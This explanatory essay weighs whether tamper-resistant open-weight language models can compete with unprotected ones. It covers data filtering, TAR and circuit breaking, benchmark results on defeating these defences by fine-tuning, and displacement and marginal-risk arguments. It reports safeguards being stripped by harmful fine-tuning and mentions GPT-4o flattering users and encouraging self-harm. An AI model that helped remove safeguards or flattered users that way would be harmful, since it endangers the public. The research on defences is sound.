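# Whether tamper-resistant open-weight AI models can compete with unprotected ones

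## Open weights, fine-tuning and built-in protection

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most people instead use language models through a website or programming interface, while the company keeps the model on its own machines and can monitor their requests. A business can adapt an open-weight model and run it privately, but a criminal can use the same methods to retrain it to help with things its developer trained it to refuse. Some developers and researchers want to build protection into the parameters themselves, so that harmful retraining works slowly or badly. They call such a model "tamper-resistant". Users can choose from many capable models without this protection that are free to download, so tamper resistance is a commercial problem as well as a technical one.

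### What a developer hands over

A language model's parameters, or weights, are numbers. The model breaks text into tokens (words or parts of words), runs them through a long chain of multiplications and additions in which the weights are the multipliers, and produces a probability for each token that could come next. *海外开源模型重新提速* (褚, 2026), a Chinese survey of the autumn's releases, reports that Beam, a model from the American start-up Reflection, has 501 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them for any one token. Training starts with weights that do nothing useful and adjusts them over trillions of tokens of text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. The result is a set of files that people can copy like any others.

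A developer can keep the weights private and offer the model only inside a chat application, let customers' programs send it requests, or let customers retrain it on the company's servers. Publishing the weights gives users more freedom than any of these options, because they can run the model on private hardware, examine it, alter it and pass on copies. A licence may forbid some of this, as the licences on Meta's Llama models do, but licences are enforced through the courts, and nothing in the files stops a user from breaking them.

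"Open-weight" also means less than "open source", although people use the terms interchangeably. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. This matters for protection because outsiders can rarely check what a developer left out of the training data.

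Developers also cannot recall open weights once they are published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, and restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released later that year, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual misusers, but people who already have copies can keep them and upload them elsewhere. A later, safer version reaches only those who choose to install it, so any protection a developer wants has to be in the weights at release.

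### What fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples to change what it knows or does. Suppose a hospital wants a model that turns doctors' notes into discharge letters in the hospital's style. It downloads an open-weight model and installs it on its own servers so no patient record leaves the building. Staff then collect 5,000 old cases, each with the notes and the letter a doctor wrote from them.

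The training program feeds the model the notes and looks at the probability it gives to each token of the real letter. Where the probability is low, the program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised it. Write *w* for the weights and *L*(*w*) for the loss, a score that is high when the model finds the real letters improbable. One step of fine-tuning is then

*w* ← *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*)

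where ∇*L*(*w*) gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the shift. Each step uses a small batch of cases. With 32 cases to a batch, three passes through the hospital's collection take about 470 steps. At the end the hospital has a derivative, a modified version of the original model, which writes passable discharge letters. A law firm could do the same with its contracts.

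Nothing in that formula depends on what the examples are about. The program that fits a model to discharge letters will fit it to instructions for making a weapon. Tampering means changing a downloaded model, by fine-tuning or otherwise, to remove safeguards or add harmful abilities, and it is common. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. (They also note that innocent fine-tuning can bring out harmful behavior. The hospital might weaken its model's safeguards without anyone there intending it.)

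### Why refusals and filters do not bind the holder

Companies that keep their weights private rely heavily on filters, which are separate programs that read the user's request or the model's answer and block what looks dangerous. These companies also watch for suspicious use and close accounts. These measures work because the company runs the server. A developer can publish a filter alongside its weights, and an honest business may want it, but whoever runs the model decides whether to switch it on. Casper and colleagues and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) both describe disabling such filters as trivial.

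Refusal training, by contrast, changes the weights, so it remains in the downloaded model. The developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals and runs the same kind of update that the hospital runs. But a model that refuses to explain a dangerous procedure generally still contains the knowledge needed to explain it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically learns a thin "wrapper" over what the model could already do, and that more fine-tuning quickly brings the hidden ability back.

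Refusal training still has some use. Many users have neither the skill nor the motive to retrain a model, and a refusal may be enough to stop them. However, the training does not constrain someone who has the weights and is willing to do some work.

### Data filtering and tamper-resistant training

There are two main ways to build in sturdier protection. The first, data filtering, removes hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues, working largely at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, did this for knowledge related to biological weapons. They drew up a list of warning terms from about 24,000 specialist documents and searched the whole training set for them. More than 90 percent of the documents in the training set contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks. In the fuller version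 of the pipeline, a small language model trained to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary biology scored the rest, and the team removed any document that scored above a threshold. This second stage used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the main model. The team then trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text and attacked them. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the hazardous subject. Developers have to choose this method early, because it applies to the first and most expensive stage of training and can't be added to an existing model. It also doesn't stop a model from using a fact it never learned when a user pastes in the paper that contains it.

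Tamper-resistant training starts from a model that may already know the dangerous material, and trains it so that later harmful fine-tuning works slowly or badly. One approach is to rehearse the attack. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples, as a misuser would, measures how much ability comes back, and then adjusts the original weights so that the next such attack recovers less. If *A*(*w*) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, the developer looks for weights that make

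*L*<sub>ordinary</sub>(*w*) − *λ* *L*<sub>harmful</sub>(*A*(*w*))

as small as possible. The first term keeps the model good at ordinary work. The second rewards weights that are still bad at the harmful task once the attack is over, and *λ* sets how much the developer cares about that. Another approach, circuit breaking, works on the model's internal signals: it leaves them alone for harmless text and scrambles them for harmful text, so that later parts of the model have nothing useful to work with. Rehearsal has an awkward limit. A model hardened against the attacks its developer thought of may fall to one that the developer did not, and Casper and colleagues observe that existing methods each train against only a narrow class. By their account, when outside teams do the attacking, the best of these methods last several hundred steps, which is about what the hospital spent on its discharge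 letters.

Neither family gives permanent protection. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. A developer can still raise the circumvention cost, which is what a misuser must spend to restore the ability that the protection removed.

### Narrow and broad protection

How much a protected model annoys its honest users depends less on which family the protection comes from than on how much it covers. Narrow protection blocks one hazardous subject and leaves other fine-tuning alone. The biology filter is an example. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in abilities unrelated to its target, so a hospital could probably train the filtered model on discharge letters and notice nothing. (Probably, because they measured general abilities and not how well the model took to a hospital's records.)

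Broad protection also hinders much ordinary fine-tuning, or removes whole classes of content. For example, a developer might delete every picture of an unclothed body from an image generator's training data so that nobody can use the model to make sexual images of real people. That would make the model useless to a publisher of dermatology textbooks. The *Singapore Consensus* mentions the narrower aim of suppressing only a model's ability to edit nude images of people photorealistically. Tamper-resistant training can be broad too. If a method made the weights resist new examples of every kind, it would prevent both the misuser and the hospital from fine-tuning the model.

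Whether protection is narrow depends on the customer. The strictest version of the biology filter dropped every document containing two or more terms from a list that included "pathogen". This removed over 8 percent of the main training set, including harmless biology. That protection is narrow for a law firm, but it removes what a virology laboratory wanted the model for.

Casper and colleagues reviewed the experiments so far and concluded that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering gives durable protection, but filtering out niche scientific topics, or simple tendencies such as toxic language, does not. They count the biology filter as a whole-field case. If the pattern holds, a developer cannot always make protection durable while keeping it as narrow as its customers would like.

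### Who publishes open-weight models

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Chinese models also made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (Guangming Online, 2026). At the start of December, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models and Amazon's Ergo led the American ones, on the measure used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Amazon (2026) published Ergo's weights on 1 December and compared the model with most of the rivals below.

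| Publisher | Country | Recent open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights public 4 November 2026) |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8 (as of September 2026) |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo (1 December 2026) |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark Open |
| Thinking Machines | United States | Inkling 2 Small (5 November 2026) |
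| Reflection | United States | Beam |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) |

These publishers are less separate than they look in a table. Thinking Machines trained Inkling 2 Small partly on reasoning it had collected from Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to 胡 (2026) in *开源AI的竞争不是“零和博弈*. It had used text from an older Kimi model for the first Inkling.

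Models like these are "unprotected" in the sense that they lack safeguards meant to survive tampering. Most have had refusal training and will usually refuse a request for help making a nerve agent, but removing those refusals takes little effort. OpenAI's gpt-oss is a partial exception because the company filtered some of its training data and attacked the model with harmful fine-tuning before release, though Casper and colleagues consider the filtering ineffective.

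## The two arguments against a protected release

People who doubt that a protected model can succeed usually make one of two arguments. They often treat them as one, though either could be right without the other. The commercial argument is that a developer pays for protection, loses customers because of it and gets little in return. The displacement argument is that protection does little for safety, because anyone it stops can download a different model.

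### The commercial argument

1. Protection costs the developer money, or makes the model worse.
2. Some customers want what the protection removes.
3. Those customers can get unprotected models of similar capability for free.
4. Protection brings the developer no matching gain.

So a developer that is out for profit leaves protection out.

Casper and colleagues come close to the last premise when they write that private companies' incentives to develop robust open-weight safeguards "are currently limited". They also looked at what ten leading publishers had written about their most-downloaded models of 2025 and found no mention of tamper-resistant training. A publisher could use such a method without disclosing it, as they point out, but a company that thought protection would win customers would presumably advertise it.

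Companies may also fear falling behind rivals that skip costly safeguards, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. No company acknowledges this fear in the safety policies reviewed for the brief.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about gain. If protection earns a developer nothing, even a one-dollar cost is enough reason to leave it out, however few customers object. The other premises determine how large the gain would have to be to justify protection. Free rivals matter because an annoyed customer can switch to one, and the developer then loses the sale. A virology laboratory might put up with a model that knows no virology if it had nothing else to use.

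### The decision as an inequality

Let *R* be the revenue the developer would earn from the model without protection, *s* the share of that revenue it would lose by protecting the model, *c* the cost of the protection and *b* whatever the developer gains from it. An unprotected release earns *R*. A protected release earns (1 − *s*)*R* − *c* + *b*. The developer does better with protection if

(1 − *s*)*R* − *c* + *b* > *R*

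which simplifies to

*b* > *c* + *sR*

Costs that are the same either way, such as the main training run, cancel out.

Suppose, for illustration, that *R* is 100 and *c* is 1, in millions of dollars. If protection drives away 5 percent of revenue, the developer needs a gain of more than 1 + 5 = 6, which a few contracts with cautious buyers might cover. If it drives away 40 percent, the gain has to exceed 41, and it is hard to imagine buyers paying that much. Tripling the cost of the protection would raise these thresholds only to 8 and 43. Cheaper methods therefore do little to help a developer whose customers leave. The result depends mostly on *s*, which in turn depends on how narrow the protection is and how good the free alternatives are.

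*R* is hard to define for a product that people download for free. The developer earns it indirectly, for example by running the model for paying customers. Open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but about 4 percent of the revenue, according to Tech Policy Press' *is open source ai really the dangerous path*, which takes the figures from Mozilla's report. Low revenue makes protection easier to justify. With *R* at 10 and *s* at 40 percent, the gain has to exceed only 5. But a company that gives its weights away may want something other than revenue, such as having everyone build on its model. *R* would then have to include that value, and could be large again.

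### The displacement argument

1. Misusers take the most useful model they can get.
2. An unprotected model exists that is just as good for their purposes.

So misuse stays the same.

Displacement happens when a misuser switches from a protected model to an unprotected one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people would misuse a new model if it were released without protection, but its developer protects it. If all 100 switch to an unprotected rival, displacement is complete and the protection has prevented no misuse. If 70 switch, 10 pay to break the protection and 20 give up, the protection has prevented a fifth of the misuse. The argument as stated requires that nobody gives up.

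The computer scientist Ion Stoica makes much the same argument in an interview with Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. Stoica doubts that restricting American developers would keep malicious actors elsewhere from getting similar capabilities once capable models are free, and asks, "What's the alternative?" Stoica was talking about restricting access to powerful AI, a much blunter measure than publishing a protected model, but the same reasoning applies. It also doesn't depend on how many developers cooperate, because if ten publishers protect their models and an eleventh doesn't, misusers can all use the eleventh's.

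The equally capable unprotected model might even be a modified copy of the protected one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for people who could not have done it themselves. Only one team then has to do the work of removing the safeguards.

Honest users switch models too. When an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face this summer, the company wanted an AI model to help it examine the malicious code. Hall reports that commercial American models refused to analyze some of it, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model. The American models ran on their owners' servers, and their refusals had nothing to do with tamper resistance. Still, *s* measures how many customers leave for that kind of reason. A good free alternative weakens a protected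 release both by taking its customers and by giving would-be misusers another model to use.

"Just as good for their purposes" is a demanding condition. Williams and colleagues considered the reverse decision, in which a company weakens its safeguards to match a careless rival's, and asked what would have to hold for misuse to stay the same. Misusers would have to know that the rival's model can help them, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from having both models instead of one. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, because misusers can do more harm by combining models with different strengths. If this is right, complete displacement is an extreme case, though the argument doesn't show how far real misusers fall short of it.

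The argument also covers only misuse. Models can also harm people who have no bad intent, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice, and Williams and colleagues expect such harm to grow with the number of people exposed. A safeguard that survived a hospital's well-intentioned fine-tuning could protect its patients even if every criminal had switched to an unprotected model.

### Marginal risk

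Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow:

marginal risk = total risk with the release − total risk without it

If an unprotected release would add no misuse because misusers already have an equally capable model, then protecting it would prevent no misuse, apart from delaying misusers who choose the protected model by mistake. Complete displacement and zero marginal risk therefore describe the same situation. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the safety organization Concordia AI and for Z.ai, the maker of GLM, accept that a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities.

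DeepSeek has now written a version of this into its rules. Under a policy published on 3 December 2026, it compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model already available. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company makes the comparison separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A weaker model can be released under ordinary procedures. One that matches or beats the existing model needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. One that reaches the level of the leading closed models also needs documented evidence of a safety margin.

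The answer depends heavily on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already released. A new release could look alarming against the first and harmless against the second. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) also allows hypothetical baselines, such as offering the same model only through a programming interface.

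If risk is measured against existing models, each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose each release adds 5 percent to the existing risk. Each increase might seem tolerable, but after twenty releases the risk is about 2.7 times what it was. Tse and colleagues warn about this compounding even though they use marginal risk themselves, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging open-weight releases against earlier ones "a slippery slope". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also describes how each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

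The essay *marginal risk is bs* objects more bluntly, treating the concept of marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. A commenter imagines three developers, each with an independent 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. Two developers make a disaster 96 percent likely, and the third raises that to 99.2 percent. Each can truthfully say it adds only 3.2 percentage points, but those three contributions sum to only 9.6 points of the 99.2 percent total.

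This is a good objection to using marginal risk as a moral excuse, but a weaker one to the displacement argument, which predicts what happens when one developer changes course and the others don't. In the example, one developer achieves little by stopping and can't make the other two stop, even though all three stopping would achieve a great deal.

Under DeepSeek's rule, a single protected release could still affect later models. An unprotected model that is strong in biology raises the reference point in that area, so DeepSeek's next model passes more easily. A protected model that never learned the biology might not raise it. The effect would depend on whether other publishers also avoid raising the reference point, and on whether DeepSeek tests the reference model as published or after tampering.

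### How the arguments depend on each other

The displacement argument is a reason to believe that protection brings the developer no matching gain. If a protected release prevents no misuse, it is hard to see what the developer would be selling or why anyone would reward it. Williams and colleagues ask, from the company's side, why it should spend money on "mitigations that don't make the world appreciably safer."

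But a developer can gain from protection that prevents no misuse. Suppose some hospitals and ministries will only buy a model whose maker took precautions, and their purchases bring in 10. With *R* = 100, *c* = 1 and *s* = 5 percent as before, the developer releases the protected model because that 10 exceeds the 6 it loses by protecting it, even though every misuser switches to another model. A court might also care less about this displacement than an economist would. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. No single mine could have saved the worker by taking precautions, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold each one liable. It is unsettled whether they would treat AI developers the same way.

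Protection can also prevent misuse and still lose money. In the earlier example, 20 misusers out of 100 gave up. The people they would have harmed benefit, but they don't know it and pay the developer nothing. If *b* is 2 and the developer needs more than 6, it leaves the protection out, although the public might gladly have paid the difference. Economists would call this an ordinary case of underprovision, like a factory that doesn't install a filter because other people breathe the smoke.

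### Developers that want more than profit

A developer motivated only by profit can decide from the inequality alone. Many developers have also published safety policies, which can give them reasons for or against a protected release.

Some companies have written the displacement argument into their safety policies. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety policies in October 2025 referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy at the time let it relax safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without them. To do so, OpenAI had to judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce it and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy allowed something similar on the ground that its own addition to the risk would be small. A company with such a policy could drop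 even a protection that cost almost nothing if it decided that the protection no longer achieved anything. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI had concluded when it released gpt-oss that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than others already available.

A policy could instead forbid releasing a dangerous model unprotected. The developer then has to choose between publishing a protected model and keeping the weights private. Write *H* for what it would earn by keeping them private. It should publish the protected model if

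(1 − *s*)*R* − *c* + *b* > *H*

With *R* = 100, *c* = 1, *s* = 40 percent and no gain from protection, the left side is 59. If *H* is 50, the developer publishes. The 40 percent loss that ruled out protection before is now worth accepting, because the developer can no longer choose the more profitable unprotected release.

DeepSeek's middle tier resembles this, since it makes mitigation a condition of publishing the weights. But it may not require tamper resistance. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes testing without the filters that run on DeepSeek's servers, and a model might pass with ordinary refusal training. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, also cautions that nobody yet knows how strictly companies will keep self-imposed commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interest.

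The commercial argument has little force for developers with a public mission, such as a university group or a state laboratory. Hedlin wants the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority, and a model built with public money might have no revenue to lose. The laboratory would still care about losing users, since a model that nobody downloads serves no public purpose. The displacement argument has more force for a laboratory than for a company, because a laboratory funded to reduce misuse has to ask where the misusers went, while a company whose customers pay for protection can ship it without asking.

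## What protection costs the developer and the honest user

The commercial argument starts from the premise that protection costs the developer money or makes the model worse. In the inequality *b* > *c* + *sR*, *c* is that expense, and a worse model raises *s*, the share of revenue the developer loses when customers leave. Researchers have measured parts of both the expense and the loss of quality on small models. The results for data filtering and tamper-resistant training differ so much that a single estimate for "protection" in general makes little sense.

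### The price of a biology filter

O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-weight models on 550 billion tokens of text, which took about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Preparing and running the full biology filter took another 2.62 × 10²⁰, or 0.83 percent as much. About 70 percent of that was preparation, in which a large language model rewrote and labelled example documents and a small classifier learned from them. The filtering run took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

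The percentage should shrink as models grow. Suppose a model uses *P* weights for each token and trains on *D* tokens. Training takes roughly *kPD* operations, where *k* was about 8 in this experiment. Running the filter takes *fD*, where *f* is the average cost of checking one token. The filter's share is then

*fD* / *kPD* = *f* / *kP*

so doubling the size of the model halves it, because the filter reads the same text however big the model is. Without the preparation, running the filter came to about 0.25 percent of training. On Beam, which uses 23 billion weights per token, the same filter would come to roughly 0.07 percent.

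On a $300 million training run, even the full 0.83 percent would be about $2.5 million, which is a small *c* for a company that can afford the run.

This arithmetic holds only if the same filter would work for a bigger model, and it might not. The training text was in English, but frontier models train on many languages and often on images, so the developer would have to extend the filter to all of them. Casper and colleagues add that larger models, which learn more from each example, may need more extensive filtering. They also ask whether a model could infer dangerous knowledge from harmless documents that the filter let through, which is hard to test on a model with only 6.9 billion weights.

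### What the filter removed

Many of the roughly 35 million documents that the strictest filter dropped were harmless. The team's list of 6,178 warning terms caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents in a test collection, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. More than a third of that collection was hazardous. Hazardous documents are much rarer on the open web, so harmless ones probably made up an even larger share of what the filter removed. The list included "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "immunosuppressive therapies", which could easily appear in a hospital's records.

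Adding the classifier kept some of these documents in the training data. In a final stage of training on 50 billion tokens of better text, the warning terms alone removed 9.36 percent of documents, and adding the classifier cut that to 4.96 percent. The team had set the classifier to reject anything with more than about a 1 percent estimated chance of being hazardous. They also trained a model with the threshold at 50 percent, which removed only 0.94 percent of the main set and 2.02 percent of the final one. A developer can therefore keep more ordinary biology by raising the threshold, at the risk of letting more dangerous material through.

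Filtering out the documents did little visible harm to general performance. Averaged over four general tests, the unfiltered model scored 56.1 percent and the filtered versions between 55.5 and 57.9. Most of the apparent improvement came from a test of predicting the last word of a passage, which has no obvious connection with biology, so differences this small probably mean little. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points.

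The models lost the knowledge the team was trying to remove. The team tested this with questions that are harmless in themselves but require expertise close to bioweapons work. When the models had to judge each possible answer separately, their accuracy fell from 36 percent to between 24 and 27 percent, about the same as guessing. When they could see all the options together, it fell from 43 percent to between 34 and 37 percent, still better than guessing.

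### How long the ignorance lasts

The 10,000-step attack on the filtered models used about 300 million tokens of hazardous-subject text and took 17 hours on two H200 chips. In the team's comparison, the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after training. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't large in absolute terms, since anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect a misuser to have more trouble getting good training text than computing time.

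To test whether filtered models could use hazardous text supplied in the prompt, the team wrote 1,000 questions from biology paper abstracts and asked each one with and without the abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered about as readily as unfiltered ones. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

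This failure is less serious than it sounds, because someone who wants to misuse the model and has the right paper already has much of what the model would have provided. It also helps honest customers. A virology laboratory can give the filtered model the laboratory's own papers and ask questions about them, which circuit breaking would prevent.

### TAR and the cost of rehearsing attacks

Filtering has to come before training, so methods that work on finished models would be valuable if they placed little burden on developers and honest users. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced the best-known such method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and applied it to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion weights.

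TAR is a form of the rehearsal method, with simulated attacks of 64 steps. Before the rehearsals begin, the developer scrambles the model's internal signals on hazardous text. When the team tried to maximize the attacked model's loss on hazardous text, the resulting weights gave a huge loss for the first few steps of an attack but a low one soon afterwards, which would not delay a misuser for long.

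They had more success with entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is about the next token:

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability the model gives to token *i*. Entropy is highest when the model finds every token equally likely. In the notation used earlier, TAR looks for weights that make

*L*<sub>ordinary</sub>(*w*) − *λH*<sub>harmful</sub>(*A*(*w*))

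as small as possible, so that the model still has no idea what comes next in a hazardous document after the attack. (The first term also keeps the model's internal signals on harmless text close to what they were.)

TAR worked against most of the attacks the team tried. The undefended model got 70.5 percent of the hazardous biology questions right. After 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the TAR model averaged 35.2 percent, while models with one of four earlier defences averaged between 61 and 66 percent.

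Protecting the model greatly reduced its general ability. Its score on the unrelated parts of MMLU fell from 67.3 to 54.7 percent when the team protected it against biology questions, from 68.2 to 56.5 for chemistry and from 68.2 to 60.7 for cybersecurity. The average loss was 10.6 points, and it would affect every customer, including those who never fine-tune anything. Much of the loss came from the scrambling stage. Without it, the biology model lost only 4.8 points and was just as resistant to attack, but it answered 47.3 percent of the hazardous questions before anyone attacked it.

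TAR also needs far more computing than ordinary fine-tuning. The team updated the weights 750 times and simulated a 64-step attack for each update, for a total of at least 48,000 simulated steps. They used eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, had to move some of the work off them to save memory, and listed the computing needed to scale to larger models as a limitation.

### What outside tests found

TAR proved less durable than its first results suggested. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) found that the outcome of a 1,000-step attack depended on the order of the attacker's training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to a fault in a software library, which had limited their own test attacks to orders already used in training. After correcting the fault, they reported that the protection held consistently for 500 steps and became unpredictable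 by 1,000. They also found hazardous text in the supposedly harmless data they had used to preserve the model's general ability. This text had left the model open to attack through prompts alone, so they removed it and retrained the model.

In a broader test, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) subjected 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights to nine kinds of tampering. Other researchers had built defences into five of the models. For each model and attack, the team tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's general ability by no more than a tenth. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to how fully and usefully the model answered harmful requests, and every model scored above 0.74.

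TAR did slightly better than the others on harmfulness and much worse on ability. It lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model. But on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, it scored about 0.18 before any attack, while the undefended model scored 0.45. About 0.08 of that 0.27 drop came from answers that weren't in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Qwen3-8B, which is free, unprotected and about the same size, scored 0.59, so it is hard to see why a customer would choose the TAR model.

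Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences from their published descriptions and applied them to three models. Two of the defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' exam scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1 and still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or more after malicious tampering. Four others left harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended score on the two models for which the team reports that comparison. Better settings reduced the capability loss from some defences. For example, Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's exam score by 14 points at its default settings and by 8 after the team tuned them, though a full-strength attack still defeated the defence.

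TamperBench tests safeguards that make a model refuse, not models that never learned the material, so its discouraging results don't contradict those for the biology filter. They do suggest that buyers should be wary of a developer's own durability figures for tamper-resistant training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, which tested three small models, found that safeguards built to resist retraining still broke easily under tampering that required fewer resources and no retraining.

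### Fine-tuning a protected model for honest work

A hospital that wants a model to write discharge letters cares less about the model's MMLU score than about how well it learns from, say, 5,000 past cases. There is little evidence on how well tamper-resistant models learn from this kind of fine-tuning.

Tamirisa and colleagues ran the most direct test. They fine-tuned two TAR models on economics texts and tested them on economics questions before and after. The model protected on biology improved from 59.7 to 64.7 percent and the one protected on chemistry from 58.6 to 62.8 percent, and neither recovered much hazardous knowledge. So fine-tuning for harmless purposes still works to some degree. But the published comparison doesn't include an unprotected model trained on the same texts. If that model had gained ten points, the protection would have removed about half the benefit of fine-tuning.

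A worse problem for the hospital is that when TAR successfully resists training on a restricted subject, the model's general ability tends to collapse too. The developer loses nothing if the person retraining the model is a misuser. But Tamirisa and colleagues warn that honest users would have to keep restricted material out of their training data or end up with a poor model. A hospital's infectious disease ward could hardly write its notes without mentioning pathogens. It is unknown whether ordinary notes would trigger the collapse, and the hospital would have to pay for the test itself.

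Researchers have tested how well filtered models keep their protection more than how well they learn from fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on Wikipedia articles for as long as in the hostile fine-tuning runs, and the models still lacked the hazardous biology knowledge. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking. This shows that a customer won't remove the filter's protection by accident, but not how good the fine-tuned model will be. Filtering changes the training data, not the training method, so there is no obvious reason for the model to learn contracts or discharge letters any worse. This would be easy to test by fine-tuning the team's published filtered and unfiltered models on the same hospital records and comparing the letters.

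Weak protection might help some honest users. Hossain and colleagues tried a mild attack of at most 64 steps, in which 2 percent of the training examples were harmful. This is similar to a company training on records that contain a little bad material. With tuned settings, the Booster defence cut the resulting harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. A business could value that even though Booster fails against determined attackers.

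### Engineering effort and delay

To build a filter, a developer needs to know what the documents it wants to remove look like. O'Brien and colleagues took their hazardous papers, and 66,360 papers on ordinary biology for comparison, from an existing collection. The researchers who made that collection reported spending over $200,000 on it, its test questions and similar material on other subjects. A developer that wanted to filter a different subject might have to pay for something similar. It would also have to decide where the subject ends, which is harder in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

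The main risk of delay is a faulty filter. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover the fault only at the end of a long training run and might then have to retrain from scratch. For a company racing to release a model, losing a few months would matter far more than the 0.83 percent. A trial on a small model should catch crude mistakes, but it can't show what a much larger model would infer from the remaining text.

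Protective measures can also backfire. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding false information about hazardous biology to the training data often raised models' scores on the hazardous questions. They had tried it on the theory that a model trained on false information would be harder to correct than one with no knowledge of the subject.

Tamper-resistant training can at least start from a finished model, but one successful run may not show that the method is reliable. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares BECON with an older method, RepNoise, by training each three times with different random starting values. After the same attack, the RepNoise models had harmfulness scores of 16, 44 and 37 (lower is better), while the BECON models scored between 25 and 27. A developer that trained once with RepNoise and got the 16 would have badly overestimated the method's protection.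 To be safe, it would have to repeat both the training and the attacks, which multiplies the cost.

The table puts these costs together. Its last column lists what the experiments leave open.

| Cost | Biology filter | TAR | Unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.6 to 0.8 percent of training | At least 48,000 simulated attack steps, on eight A100 chips, for an 8-billion-weight model | How strict a filter a frontier model needs; TAR's cost at hundreds of billions of weights |
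| General ability | From 0.5 points lower to 1.8 higher on the average of four tests | 7.5 to 12.6 points lower on MMLU; about 27 lower on MMLU-Pro | The effect of either on a frontier model |
| Benign fine-tuning | Protection survives it | 4 to 5 points gained in economics; restricted material in the data can ruin the result | How a protected model compares with an unprotected twin on a customer's task |
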